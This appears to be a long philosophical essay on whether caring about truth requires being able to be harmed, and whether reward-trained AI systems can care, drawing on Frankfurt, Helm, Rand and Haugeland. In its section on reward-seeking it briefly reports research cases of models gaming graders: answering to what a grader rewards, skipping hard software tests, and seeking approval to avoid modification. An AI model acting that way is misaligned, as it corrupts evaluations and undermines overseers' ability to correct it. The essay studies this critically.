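# Whether caring about truth requires being able to be harmed, and whether systems trained on reward can care about it

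## The claim, and the terms it turns on

According to a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence, present machines cannot care about truth, because nothing can care whether it is right unless being wrong can hurt it. The philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith wrote in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 opinion essay for Scientific American, that "there have to be stakes, real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable."

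In his next sentence, Smith says that a system with judgment must care about what it is thinking about and must, in a phrase he took from the philosopher John Haugeland, "give a damn". By judgment he meant deliberation that answers to the world and not just to the system's own representations of it. He made the same demand in a 2019 book. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell (2026) quotes the book's requirement that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it", and adds her own view that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's view to ChatGPT.

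Smith's essay puts the sentence about threats next to the sentence about caring but gives no argument from one to the other. It also doesn't specify the kind of threat. Being wrong can lead to a broken leg, a ruined hope, a lawsuit or a failed test, and the claim is much easier to believe for some of these than for others.

A separate argument leads to the same conclusion. Many AI systems learn from a numerical score, and according to this argument, a system that works for its score values truth only as a way to raise it. Giving such a system a fragile body would not answer this objection.

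### Caring about truth, accuracy and honesty

Caring about truth, as the term is used here, means wanting to get things right for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. It differs from accuracy and honesty. A thermometer that reads 21 degrees in a room at 21 degrees is accurate because its reading matches the facts, which requires no motives. A witness who swears that the car was blue because she remembers it as blue is honest even if the car was green, since honesty means saying only what one believes. Suppose a scientist who has spent ten years on a theory runs an experiment that could refute it, gets the bad result and publishes. She cares about truth if she did so because she wanted to know how things stand, and would have wanted to know even with no reputation to gain by it.

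Caring about truth does not guarantee accuracy, since the scientist may still be mistaken. It does not guarantee honesty either. A historian can care intensely about what happened in 1914 and lie to a rival about which archive holds the papers. A person can also be honest without caring about truth, as when a witness tells the truth only because she fears a perjury charge.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the neighbouring notions an exact form. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true. It is honest if it states S only if it believes S, and undeluded if it believes S only if S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone leaves room for any number of falsehoods. They describe one route to them that bears directly on training. Suppose a developer rewards a system for stating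 something false and also penalises it for saying what it does not believe. Coming to believe the falsehood satisfies both demands at once, and they call the result "strategic delusion". (A system with no beliefs that never speaks passes all three definitions trivially.)

None of these definitions includes a motive. For truthfulness, at least, this was deliberate, because Evans and colleagues wanted a standard that an outsider could check without asking why a system said what it said. Meeting all three definitions therefore doesn't show whether a system cares about truth.

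Accuracy and honesty differ in measurement as well as in definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first asked language models about matters of fact in situations that gave them a reason to say something false. It then asked about each matter three more times in neutral terms, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Accuracy was scored by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the first statement with the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (a rank correlation of −0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. But because accuracy can rise while honesty falls, a higher score on factual questions is not evidence that a model is more honest, let alone that it cares about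 truth.

### Four things "vulnerable" can mean

A surgeon misreads a scan and removes healthy tissue. The mistake has three different kinds of consequence for her: she is wretched because she cared about the patient, the hospital suspends her and the family sues, and she reads scans differently from then on. It does not injure her own body, which would be a fourth kind.

The harm she escaped is bodily. A system has bodily vulnerability if its errors can damage or destroy it, as a climber's misjudgement of ice can kill him. A walking robot has some of this vulnerability, because misjudging a staircase can damage it. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle does not, because its servers run exactly as before.

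Her wretchedness is a case of vulnerability to loss, which is being worse off, by one's own standards, when what one cares about goes badly. The loss doesn't require any damage to the person. A mathematician who finds a hole in her proof has lost something even if nobody else ever notices. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt tied caring to this kind of vulnerability, and some readers of Smith seem to have it in mind. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Joshua Schrier's review in Philosophy Now, summarizes Smith's complaint as AI having no "skin in the game", so that the outcome of a calculation means nothing to it. Schrier contrasts this with a system that might refuse to label a picture "cat" because the cat would then be served for dinner. The phrase "skin in the game" suggests that the system itself could be harmed, but in this example the cat and the host would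 suffer. On this reading, the machine lacks concern for them, which is different from lacking a body that can be harmed.

The suspension and the lawsuit are sanctions. A speaker is vulnerable to sanction if others can blame or punish her for what she says or does. Evans and colleagues point out that legal penalties and social censure for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, that employees who lie may be personally liable, and that AI systems cannot be held to account in the same way. A philosophical version of the point draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment in a practice where speakers keep score of one another's commitments. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), language models produce sentences that people then assess, but the models do not keep score themselves and so have no standing in the practice to lose.

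Her new way of reading scans is an example of correction, which means being changed by feedback about one's errors. Correction can hurt, but it doesn't have to. A technician who recalibrates a kitchen scale corrects it without harming it. Correction needs to be distinguished from sanction because the training of AI systems consists largely of correction, but words like "reward" and "penalty" make it sound like praise and blame. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reward signals are a kind of feedback, but that the system does not understand them as reasons, cannot consider whether to accept them, and bears no responsibility for its output. That may not be true of every system, but the kitchen scale is enough to show that correction is possible without sanction.

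### How strong is "requires"?

To say that caring requires vulnerability can also mean several things, even after we have settled on a kind of vulnerability.

On the strictest reading, being vulnerable is part of what caring is, just as owing something is part of being a debtor. If so, no engineering could produce an invulnerable system that cares. To challenge this reading, a critic would need to describe, coherently, one being that cares and has nothing to lose.

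A weaker claim, about origins, is that creatures came to care about getting things right only because errors hurt them, and that nothing else could have made them care. A claim like this can be true for a long time and then stop being true. For most of history every diamond came out of the ground, but that was never part of what a diamond is, and laboratories now make them. Anyone defending the claim about origins therefore has to show that no other process could produce caring about truth, and evidence about how animals evolved can only partly show this.

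The weakest reading of the claim is about evidence. We have better reason to think a forecaster means what she says if she bets her savings on it, and we may never be able to tell whether a system cares about truth until it has something at risk. But that would be a limit on our knowledge. The system might care all along, and a better test would let us tell.

Smith's "have to" and "must" suggest that he intends the strictest reading, though he does not say so. An author can easily confuse the readings by offering evidence about how caring originated (living things that ignored reality died) and then drawing a conclusion about what caring is.

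### Learning from reward

The second argument depends on how these systems learn. In reinforcement learning, behaviour followed by a high numerical score, called the reward, becomes more likely.

A simple example is a program that answers one question, "What is the capital of Australia?", with either "Canberra" or "Sydney". It stores a number for each reply, called the preference for that reply. The chance that it answers "Canberra" is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the preference for "Canberra" minus the preference for "Sydney". Both preferences start at 0, so the two replies are equally likely at first. A marker gives 1 point for the right reply and 0 for the wrong one.

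After each try, the program adjusts its preferences by a rule that appears in *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction*, a set of notes on the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The program subtracts the average reward so far from the reward it just received. It multiplies this difference by one minus the probability of the reply it gave, and adds the result to its preference for that reply. For the other reply, it multiplies the difference by that reply's probability and subtracts the result from the preference. The rule also multiplies each change by a step size, which is 1 here. To keep the arithmetic short, this example holds the average at 0.5.

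- On the first try the program happens to say "Canberra" and scores 1, which is 0.5 above average. The preference for "Canberra" rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the preference for "Sydney" falls by 0.25. The chance of "Canberra" next time is now about 62%.
- On the second try it happens to say "Sydney" and scores 0, which is 0.5 below average. The preference for "Sydney" falls by about 0.31 and the preference for "Canberra" rises by as much. The chance of "Canberra" is now about 75%.

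After many more tries the program will say "Canberra" almost every time. If the marker instead believes that the capital is Sydney, the arithmetic is the same with the names exchanged, and after two tries the program says "Sydney" 75% of the time. The rule uses only the score, so any connection between the program's replies and the truth depends on the marker.

The second try is also a clear example of correction, because a wrong reply led to a low score, which changed the program. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether any of this counts as harm.

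### Training on human approval

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to continue text from a very large collection of text. Developers then train them further, and a central method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second program, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

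The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B to be 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If people choose a confident answer over a hesitant one 73 times in 100, the confident answer scores about one point higher. That difference reflects the preferences of the people who compared the answers. If they liked the confidence and could not check the content, reinforcement learning will favour confidence whether or not the content justifies it. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says this is why training can keep raising the score after the answers have stopped improving, unless developers restrain it.

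Human approval is no longer the only source of reward. Lambert describes a newer kind of training that uses tasks with checkable answers, where a program can verify a sum or run a piece of code. The score on these tasks follows the facts much more closely than a person's opinion does. But most of what people ask about, such as a disputed diagnosis or a politician's motives, can't be checked this way.

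### Reward-trained and reward-seeking systems

Learning from reward does not imply that a system wants reward. A reward-trained system is one that reward has shaped, whatever it now aims at, while a reward-seeking system aims to obtain reward. The quiz program is certainly reward-trained, but it cannot be said to pursue its score, because it has no representation of that score when it answers.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that more capable systems, too, can be trained on reward without coming to seek it. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever processing led it to do so, and that processing concerned rubbish and bins, not buttons. To test which aim has formed, Turner proposes offering the agent a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. He calls an agent that reliably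 takes the reward a "reward optimizer". He thinks training will seldom produce one, though he limits the claim to a common family of learning methods and says he had not yet analysed systems that begin as language models.

Training can also produce a third kind of goal, one that coincides with the designers' goal and with reward during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent earned reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin or the reward. Similarly, a chatbot that gets points for true answers might come to aim at truth, at the score, at pleasing whoever is marking, or at something that merely went along with these during training.

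Reward-seeking does occur, however. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research define it as representing the grader and acting on what one believes the grader rewards. They report that an OpenAI model, partway through training, answered 4 when asked for a random odd number alongside stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. Since a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them, their measurement does not rely on its stated reasoning. They train two copies of one model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences, and measure how far the copies' behaviour diverges.

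Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, is different from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that marks difficult software tests as "skip" out of habit, without considering reward. A reward-seeker may also behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well.

### The two arguments

With these terms in hand, both arguments can take a form in which each step is open to challenge. The argument from vulnerability has three premises:

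1. A system cares about truth only if its errors matter to it.
2. Errors matter to a system only if they can harm it.
3. Errors cannot harm a reward-trained system.

If all three premises are true, no reward-trained system cares about truth. But "harm" has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and the argument is weakest here. If harm means bodily damage, premise 3 is plausible for a chatbot but premise 2 is doubtful, since the mathematician's error matters to her without injuring her body. If harm means loss in what one cares about, premise 2 is almost a truism. Premise 3 then means that nothing a reward-trained system cares about can go badly because of its errors, which anyone who believes the system cares about truth will deny. If harm means mere correction, premise 3 is false, because feedback about errors changes these systems all the time. Sanction falls somewhere between these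 meanings.

The argument from reward also has three:

4. A reward-trained system aims, in the end, at reward and at nothing else.
5. A system that aims only at reward values truth only as a means to reward.
6. Caring about truth is wanting to get things right for its own sake, and not only as a means.

Premise 6 is the definition already given, which relies on a standard distinction between two kinds of goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call goals that are ends in themselves terminal and goals that serve some further end instrumental. Premise 4 is where systems trained on reward are most easily confused with systems that seek it. Even showing that a system seeks reward would not be enough, because, as Højmark and colleagues say, it may seek a grader's approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. That objective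 could in principle be truth. The confusion is common because theorists want reward to be both the simple signal that updates a learner and the thing the learner is trying to achieve, a puzzle de Font Reaulx describes in slides from 2026.

The next section examines what it is to care about anything, which bears on premise 1 and on premise 2 when harm means loss. The section on commitment and responsibility tests premise 2 with sanction in place of harm, and the section on living bodies tests it with bodily damage. A separate section examines whether a creature that suffers for its errors learns to get things right or only to stay alive, which bears on the claim about origins. An account of what reward does inside a trained system then tests premises 3 and 4. The hardest test of premise 5 comes from formal models of ideal agents that can falsify their own evidence. The section on rewards for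 accuracy examines how much premise 6's contrast between means and end matters when the reward itself follows the truth. The tests of language models bear on the conclusion that the two arguments share.

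## Whether caring about something means being able to lose by it

Harry Frankfurt, who gave "bullshit" its technical sense, also wrote an account of caring that several later writers start from. *The importance of what we care about* (1982) treats caring as a subject of its own, alongside the study of knowledge and ethics. Frankfurt says that a person who cares about something is invested in it and makes himself "vulnerable to losses and susceptible to benefits" depending on whether the thing fares worse or better (quoted in Szabat 2014, *Dlaczego to, o co się troszczymy, jest dla nas ważne*).

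Because a retired teacher cares about her village school, she is worse off if the council closes it and better off if it thrives, even though she keeps her pension either way and has no grandchildren there.

Frankfurt distinguishes caring from wanting. A review of his book *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his example of wanting an ice cream cone simply for the pleasure of eating it. It doesn't follow that he cares about eating it, so a person can want something for its own sake without caring about it. One difference is that caring persists. *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* (Rousse 2016) explains that a desire can last only a moment, while someone who cares sees himself as having a future and guides himself by reference to the thing he cares about. By that standard, a passing wish to know the height of a tower doesn't count as caring about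 truth.

In another passage that Szabat quotes, Frankfurt says that something can be important to a person whether or not he cares about it, or can become important just because he cares. Asbestos in the walls is important to a family that has never heard of asbestos. The school is important to the teacher because she cares about it. If a false belief about mushrooms can kill a man, the truth about mushrooms is important to him in the way that asbestos is important to the family. But he may still not care about that truth and pick whatever looks tasty. Bodily vulnerability is therefore not enough for caring, though this leaves open whether caring requires it.

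In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2004) later argued that people can care about things, not just want them, because they can step back from their own desires and approve or reject them. Small children and nonhuman animals, he says, act on whichever impulse is strongest. By this standard, they want things but do not care about them.

### Caring as a pattern of emotions

Others reject that conclusion. Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, observes that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care, and argues from this that caring does not depend on reflection or evaluation. *Five Theses About Caring* holds that some animals can care too, and that caring is not itself an emotion and does not reduce to belief or desire.

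In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm argues against the version of Frankfurt's view on which caring is a wholehearted decision to endorse a desire. Someone can endorse a desire to help the victims of a distant famine, have no conflicting desire, and still not really care about them. A parent whose child has rejected him can wish he cared less, and so be far from wholehearted, but still care about the child.

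On Helm's account, caring about a goal means wanting it and also feeling fear when something threatens it, hope when it comes within reach, anger at people who get in the way and frustration at repeated failure. A single pang of fear is not enough, because the responses have to fit together and stay focused on the same thing, including in situations that have not yet come up. Dogs and cats can show this pattern, so Helm says that they genuinely care about things, though they cannot care about what they care about.

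On Frankfurt's account, a chatbot that cared about truth would need a lasting concern with getting things right that shapes its other aims. It would also need some attitude towards its own motives, such as wanting concern for accuracy to move it more than the wish to please. The concern may be able to last, because the same trained parameters stay in place after each conversation ends. The attitude is harder to establish, because a language model can produce sentences about its motives whether or not it has any attitude towards them.

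Helm's account doesn't require reflection, but it does require emotions, and Helm distinguishes genuine emotions from simulated ones. He describes Martin, an executive who feels little about his daughter's soccer games but thinks he should. Martin makes himself pay attention and imitates the right reactions. As long as he reacts because he thinks he ought to, the emotion is a simulation, however habitual it becomes. If he no longer reacts for that reason, but simply because the situation calls for it, the emotion is genuine. The same distinction applies to a chatbot that apologises for a wrong date. It may be responding to the error or producing what a sorry person would write, and the apology reads the same in both cases. But Martin already had a capacity for emotion, so his case doesn't show that practice could give one to a machine.

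A third account looks easier for a machine to satisfy. According to the Attentional Theory in *The unity of caring and the rationality of emotion*, caring about something consists of two dispositions: to attend to it and the considerations that bear on it, and to respond to the reasons those considerations provide. Emotions, on this theory, are instances of these dispositions. A theorem-proving program that looked for gaps in its proofs and reopened a proof when it found one would partly meet these conditions, even if it felt nothing. It would be harder to show that the program treats a gap as a reason to doubt the proof, rather than merely avoiding whatever has lowered its score in the past.

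### The Stoic sage

In *Care and vulnerability*, May (2024) describes care as having two features. What someone cares about is important to them, and they feel a sense of loss, such as grief, regret or anger, if something threatens it. He asks whether someone could care without the second feature. Buddhism and Stoicism both seem to aim to protect people from vulnerability. If caring always involves vulnerability, successful Buddhists and Stoics cannot care about anything. May calls this an odd thing to say, but he doesn't think the oddness settles the matter.

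The ancient Stoics described an ideal person, the sage, whom no misfortune distresses but who still feels joy, caution and a reasonable kind of wishing. An astronomer with a sage's temperament might work on tables of the planets for thirty years and then find that they are wrong. He would throw them out without distress and start again the same afternoon.

The astronomer certainly behaves like someone who cares about getting the planets right. He looks for errors and would turn down a comfortable falsehood. On Helm's account, his emotional pattern lacks the frustration and grief it should include. But Helm argues that caring makes no sense in someone who would not respond emotionally *no matter what*, and the astronomer would feel joy if the new tables worked, so it is at least unclear that Helm has to deny that he cares.

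The astronomer is a good counterexample to the claim that caring requires distress. He is a weaker counterexample to the claim that caring requires having something to lose, because thirty years of wrong tables set back his project whether or not they upset him. A strict Stoic would say he has lost nothing, because only virtue is good and he still has his. But then it is doubtful that he cares about the planets. He may care only about conducting his inquiries well, which he can do even when they fail.

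### Rand's indestructible robot

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand made a much stronger claim. She asks readers to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts, but that nothing can affect, damage or destroy. The robot could have no values, she says, because it would have "nothing to gain or to lose". She defines a value as whatever one acts to gain or keep, which is broader than caring, so if she is right, the robot could not care about truth either.

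*Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* sets out Rand's argument that values exist only for living things: a thing is valuable only *for* some entity, and only if that entity faces alternatives, which no non-living thing does. The problem is the word "alternatives". Rand held that existence or nonexistence is the only fundamental one. But a robot trying to find out whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two also faces an alternative unrelated to its survival, since it may or may not find out.

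Rand's robot is indestructible, but it also cannot be changed in any respect, so it cannot see, learn or revise a belief. It could not care about truth, but its inability to learn is enough to explain why. A fairer test would use an indestructible robot that can learn. An essay published by IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, disagrees with Rand about this version and argues that an indestructible robot with human abilities would have values.

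Robert Nozick, the political philosopher, criticised Rand's argument in a 1971 article. According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a hostile summary, he asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it. If so, the machine would have values but nothing at risk. He also pointed out that if life is valuable because all values depend on it, then so is anything else that all values depend on, which on Rand's argument includes being mortal and destructible.

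The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) reports another objection, that Rand assumes a non-living thing cannot come to harm. Real robots can break, sometimes through their own failures, so by her standard they could have values. This objection does not dispute that having values requires being vulnerable, which only Nozick's question about programming challenges.

Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand, defended the link in a 1977 letter to Nozick, now public on Check Your Premises, a site of the Ayn Rand Society. He imagined the indestructible robot gathering stones into piles and leaving footprints as it walked. Apart from what its designers wanted, he saw no reason to call the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect. We can make that distinction for a heart, because pumping blood helps keep the animal alive and making a thumping sound does not. Nothing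 helps or hinders the robot's survival, so Binswanger concluded that it has effects but no goals.

We can also tell a goal from a side effect without appealing to survival. An observer could scatter the stones and see whether the robot piles them up again, then move it onto bare rock and see whether it looks for mud to leave prints in. If it rebuilds the piles by whatever means it has but doesn't look for mud, then the piles, not the footprints, explain its behaviour. Turner's test, which makes an agent choose between the task and the reward, relies on the same idea. A thermostat would pass a crude version of the test, and nobody thinks thermostats care. Binswanger is right that caring takes more than this, but he gives no reason to think that the further requirement is mortality.

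*Immortality and Value*, a later defence from the Atlas Society, makes the more modest claim that Rand meant an immortal being would not *need* values. That may be right, but people care about many things they do not need, such as prime numbers.

### A god and a dying mathematician

Two further cases separate loss from bodily harm more clearly than the robot does. The first is a god whom nothing can injure but who does not know everything. She wants to know how many grains of sand are on a certain beach, counts them and gets the number wrong. Her body, if she has one, is unharmed, but she has failed to get what she wanted and would be sorry to find out. If this description makes sense, bodily vulnerability is not part of what caring is. Someone who thinks it is could object that the story wrongly gives a human mind to an inhuman being. That may be true, but anyone who thinks the story is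 impossible still has to identify the contradiction in it.

An all-knowing god who loves truth is a harder case, because she can never be wrong and so loving truth can never leave her worse off. Frankfurt's account might still cover her if it requires only that she *would* be worse off *if* she were wrong. Similarly, a father whose daughter is perfectly safe still cares about her, and part of his caring is how he would react if she were in danger. But it isn't obvious what such a conditional tells us about the god, since she could not be wrong, whereas the daughter could be in danger. The god may be an exception to Frankfurt's account, but she has little bearing on machines, since all of them can make mistakes.

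The dying mathematician has an hour to live, and a colleague is checking her last proof. She is not invulnerable, but an error in the proof can have no further consequences for her. A gap won't kill her sooner, nobody will dismiss or sue her over it, and she has no time left to become a better mathematician. She still wants to know whether the proof works. She even satisfies Frankfurt's condition that a person who cares must look ahead, though only by an hour.

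### What survives of the claim

Apart from the all-knowing god, these cases leave Frankfurt's claim standing. They do change what anyone can do with it.

1. If a person cares about something, her fortunes rise and fall with it.
2. So a person who cares can lose. Vulnerability to loss is a necessary condition of caring, in the logician's sense that caring never occurs without it.
3. It doesn't follow that the vulnerability has to be there first. A gambler can lose money on a horse because he has bet on it. He did not need to be able to lose on that horse before he placed the bet. Frankfurt's wording, that a person who cares *makes himself* vulnerable, fits the gambler well.
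4. An engineer therefore cannot install this vulnerability as a separate part and then wait for caring to follow. Nor can a critic show that it is missing just by pointing out that the system has no body to injure.
5. The loss need not be bodily, as the mathematician and the sand-counting god show.

So if "harm" means loss, a critic cannot support premise 3, that errors cannot harm a reward-trained system, by pointing to the system's sturdy hardware. But perhaps a being needs something before it can care, as the gambler needed money before he could bet. A critic who could say what that is, and show that machines lack it, could support the premise without assuming it.

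### Whether an invulnerable being could have come to care

A defender of the view that caring requires vulnerability can grant that an invulnerable being might care, but argue that it could never have *come* to care without a history of danger. Frankfurt's later work offers some support. Rousse reports that Frankfurt thought an instinct for self-preservation, which he called the "love of living", underlies the importance of everything else we care about. Frankfurt even treated the need to avoid boredom as a form of this instinct. He also suggested that perhaps nothing entirely indifferent to itself is really a person.

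Rousse thinks Frankfurt is wrong here. People who ask how to live have to start from what already matters to them, but they can revise that starting point, so biology doesn't permanently fix any commitment. If Rousse is right, the instinct could explain how caring began without determining what people care about now.

The reply is a claim about where caring comes from, so its defender has to rule out other sources, namely design, teaching and training. The defender also has to specify who must have been in danger. Hardly any mathematicians came to care about primes because false beliefs about primes had hurt them. If danger played a part, it was mostly danger to their ancestors, and they inherited the results. A defender who accepts that caring can be inherited in this way has to explain why a system that mortal people built and trained on their writing could not inherit something too.

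Suppose a doctor could make the dying mathematician indestructible overnight. It is hard to believe that she would wake up with no interest in her proof. If she would still care, then an invulnerable being can care, and the reply is only about how caring starts. Frankfurt took a similar line on responsibility for one's own character. He says it depends on our current effort to define and manage ourselves, not on how we came to be this way. The larger claim that all value comes from living things' need to maintain themselves rests on biology as well as on cases like these, and needs separate examination.

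### Loss for a being without feelings

The other possibility is that only a being with feelings can lose anything. If so, a machine without feelings can't lose anything and, by Frankfurt's account, cares about nothing.

There are good reasons to hold this view. A thermostat that misses its setting all winter is no worse off. May describes loss as something that a person senses, in grief, regret or anger. Rand, too, held that people first become aware of good and bad through pleasure and pain. If a system feels nothing, it is hard to say what "worse off by its own lights" could mean for it. Anyone who takes this view can use the argument from vulnerability against a machine, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that the machine has no feelings, and a fragile body would matter only if it brought feelings with it.

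The opposing view is that a being loses when something it is committed to goes badly, and that feelings only register the loss. Suppose the colleague finds a fatal gap in the mathematician's proof and, out of kindness, tells her that it works. She wanted to know whether it worked, and she dies happy but mistaken about it. Most people would say that she lost something she cared about and never felt the loss. It also seems backwards to say that loss consists in grief, because people grieve over losses that have already happened.

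Some of what Frankfurt says supports this view. According to Rousse, he held that mattering is not a subjective feeling and that caring is about what a person is prepared to do. In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt describes love as essentially a matter of the will, consisting of desires, intentions and commitments. If caring works this way, a machine that persistently pursued the truth for its own sake would lose something whenever it got things wrong, whether or not it felt anything.

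But Frankfurt doesn't clearly support this view, since on Rousse's reading of him, a person who cares about something is also "affectively vulnerable" to how it fares. The deceived mathematician doesn't settle the question either, because she can feel, and the truth would have crushed her. Someone who thinks feeling is necessary can say that unfelt losses count only for beings that could have felt them. These arguments do more to show that a loss is different from the feeling of it than to show that a being with no feelings can have a loss.

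People who think commitment is enough for caring have to explain why a thermostat doesn't count. They can require persistence, flexibility about means and a willingness to put the truth ahead of other aims, but these all come in degrees, and it is not clear how much would be enough. People who think caring requires emotion have to say whether emotions must be felt. Helm defines emotions as passive, motivating responses to apparent good or bad effects on something one cares about. A state inside a machine might meet that definition without feeling like anything. But Helm also calls emotions evaluative *feelings*, and if he means that they must be felt, such a state would not qualify.

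The evidence needed to support premise 3 depends on which view is right. If loss requires feeling, a critic needs evidence that reward-trained systems do not feel. If commitment is enough, the critic needs evidence about what such a system keeps pursuing when it is no longer rewarded for truth.

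## The argument from commitment and responsibility

If commitment is enough for caring, anyone who denies that machines can care needs a reason to think they cannot be committed to anything. John Haugeland, the philosopher from whom Smith took the phrase "give a damn", offered one when he argued that machines lack a kind of responsibility needed to care about truth, or even to have their own thoughts about the world.

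### What a reader needs

Haugeland first complained that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" in a 1979 essay on language. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) reviews the essay and applies it to current language models. Haugeland wanted to know what it takes to understand ordinary text. One of his examples is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar and a dictionary don't settle whether the coat or the tub was wet, so a reader also needs everyday knowledge about wet coats.

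Following a longer text requires more of a reader. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's course notes on the essay, includes the story of Khoja, who sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out. His hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon back in the sky and is proud of his good work. To follow the story, a reader has to keep the whole scene in mind, including what Khoja has misunderstood.

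Haugeland thought that stories also involve guilt, folly and self-respect, and that only a being that cares about who it is can care about them. He concluded that only such a being can read.

Language models now handle the raincoat sentence easily, and Lemelin grants that they appear to meet every condition in the essay except this last one. In 1979, Haugeland wrote that machines lacked any personality "at present", which left room for later machines to have one. He was much firmer in a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, where he says he is "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility for what they value and do. His argument for this differs from the one about reading.

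### The later argument

Haugeland developed the later argument in *Authentic intentionality* (2002) and summarised it in the interview. It starts from the question of how one thing can be about another. A street map is about a city only because people made it and use it as a map of that city. Haugeland calls this kind of aboutness "derivative" and asks what a thinker needs in order to have the "original" kind, which doesn't come from anyone else.

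His main example is science. Suppose a chemist burns something in a sealed flask and finds that the flask weighs less than before. She accepts a law that implies its mass should not have changed. Applied to her case, the argument has six steps.

1. Her thought is about the flask only if it can be wrong, and only if the flask itself makes the difference between right and wrong. If thoughts could never fail, it would be empty to say that any of them succeeded.
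2. Her mistakes must be able to show up. For this she needs a skilled practice, such as weighing, and laws that fit only some of the results she might get. The low reading is a problem only because it conflicts with the law.
3. She has to insist that her readings and her laws agree. If she shrugs at the conflict, the law rules out nothing for her. Haugeland says that someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist.
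4. Insisting means trying to resolve the conflict. She weighs the flask again in case the reading was wrong, then looks for a leak in case the method was. Haugeland calls this "ordinary" responsibility and says that it mostly succeeds.
5. If it keeps failing, she must be ready to give up the law, or even the whole way of understanding burning that depends on it. This is a second and deeper responsibility. Haugeland says the distinctively human kind of original aboutness requires it, "at least sometimes and in some people".
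6. Computers cannot take responsibility. So whatever their symbols are about, they are about it only derivatively, as the street map is.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is a problem because "insist" can mean very little. In a weak sense, even a laboratory balance insists on agreement if it sounds an alarm and stops recording whenever two readings disagree. Haugeland needs a stronger sense that applies to the chemist but not to the balance.

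He supports the sixth step by contrasting following rules with choosing to follow them. A person can refuse to do as she is told, he says, but a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He considers the reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is also just following a higher-priority rule, and calls it "absurd, and even vile". Many people would agree, but he doesn't explain in the interview how to tell a person who refuses from a machine following a higher-priority rule.

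Haugeland's objection is different from the better-known one by John Searle, who imagined himself following written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Haugeland thinks this is beside the point, because people hoped that the whole system would understand Chinese, and nobody claimed that the part following the rules would. So he doesn't think that processing symbols by rule in itself rules out understanding.

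### What the chemist can lose

When Haugeland says that scientists take risks, he means that they put their claims and theories at risk. An experiment could refute a chemist's law without harming her.

But the fifth step does put the chemist herself at risk. If chemistry as she knows it collapses, she loses the work that made her a chemist. In a passage that Lemelin quotes, Haugeland asks, "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" He took the idea from Martin Heidegger, who wrote that people must face up to their own death. As Lemelin explains Haugeland's reading, this death is the collapse of a way of living, of the norms that gave it sense, and of the person's idea of who she is, rather than the end of a biological life.

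Her risk is therefore a form of vulnerability to loss. Like the gambler's, it comes from her commitment, because she could not lose a life in chemistry if she had never taken it up.

Kim and Jo, in *AI is incapable of telling the truth*, also draw on Heidegger, but for them the body and its death are essential. They argue that humans speak truthfully because their mortal existence is at stake in every word. AI has no body, anxiety or conscience, so it risks nothing and only recombines what people have already said. Following Michel Foucault, they connect truth with the meaning that speakers give to their own experience. For example, a patient may not accept a doctor's standard description of pain as the truth about her own. They do not mean truth in the sense of matching the facts, which a chatbot can do when it names the right capital.

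A machine that has never been in pain can't truthfully report its own pain because it has none to report, whether or not it is mortal. It is also hard to believe that a person stakes her existence on telling a stranger when the next bus leaves. Haugeland's account of anxiety doesn't require a mortal body either. He uses Heidegger's term "anxiety" for the crisis that occurs when a way of understanding the world stops working, and an immortal chemist could go through that too.

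### Smith's coffee cup

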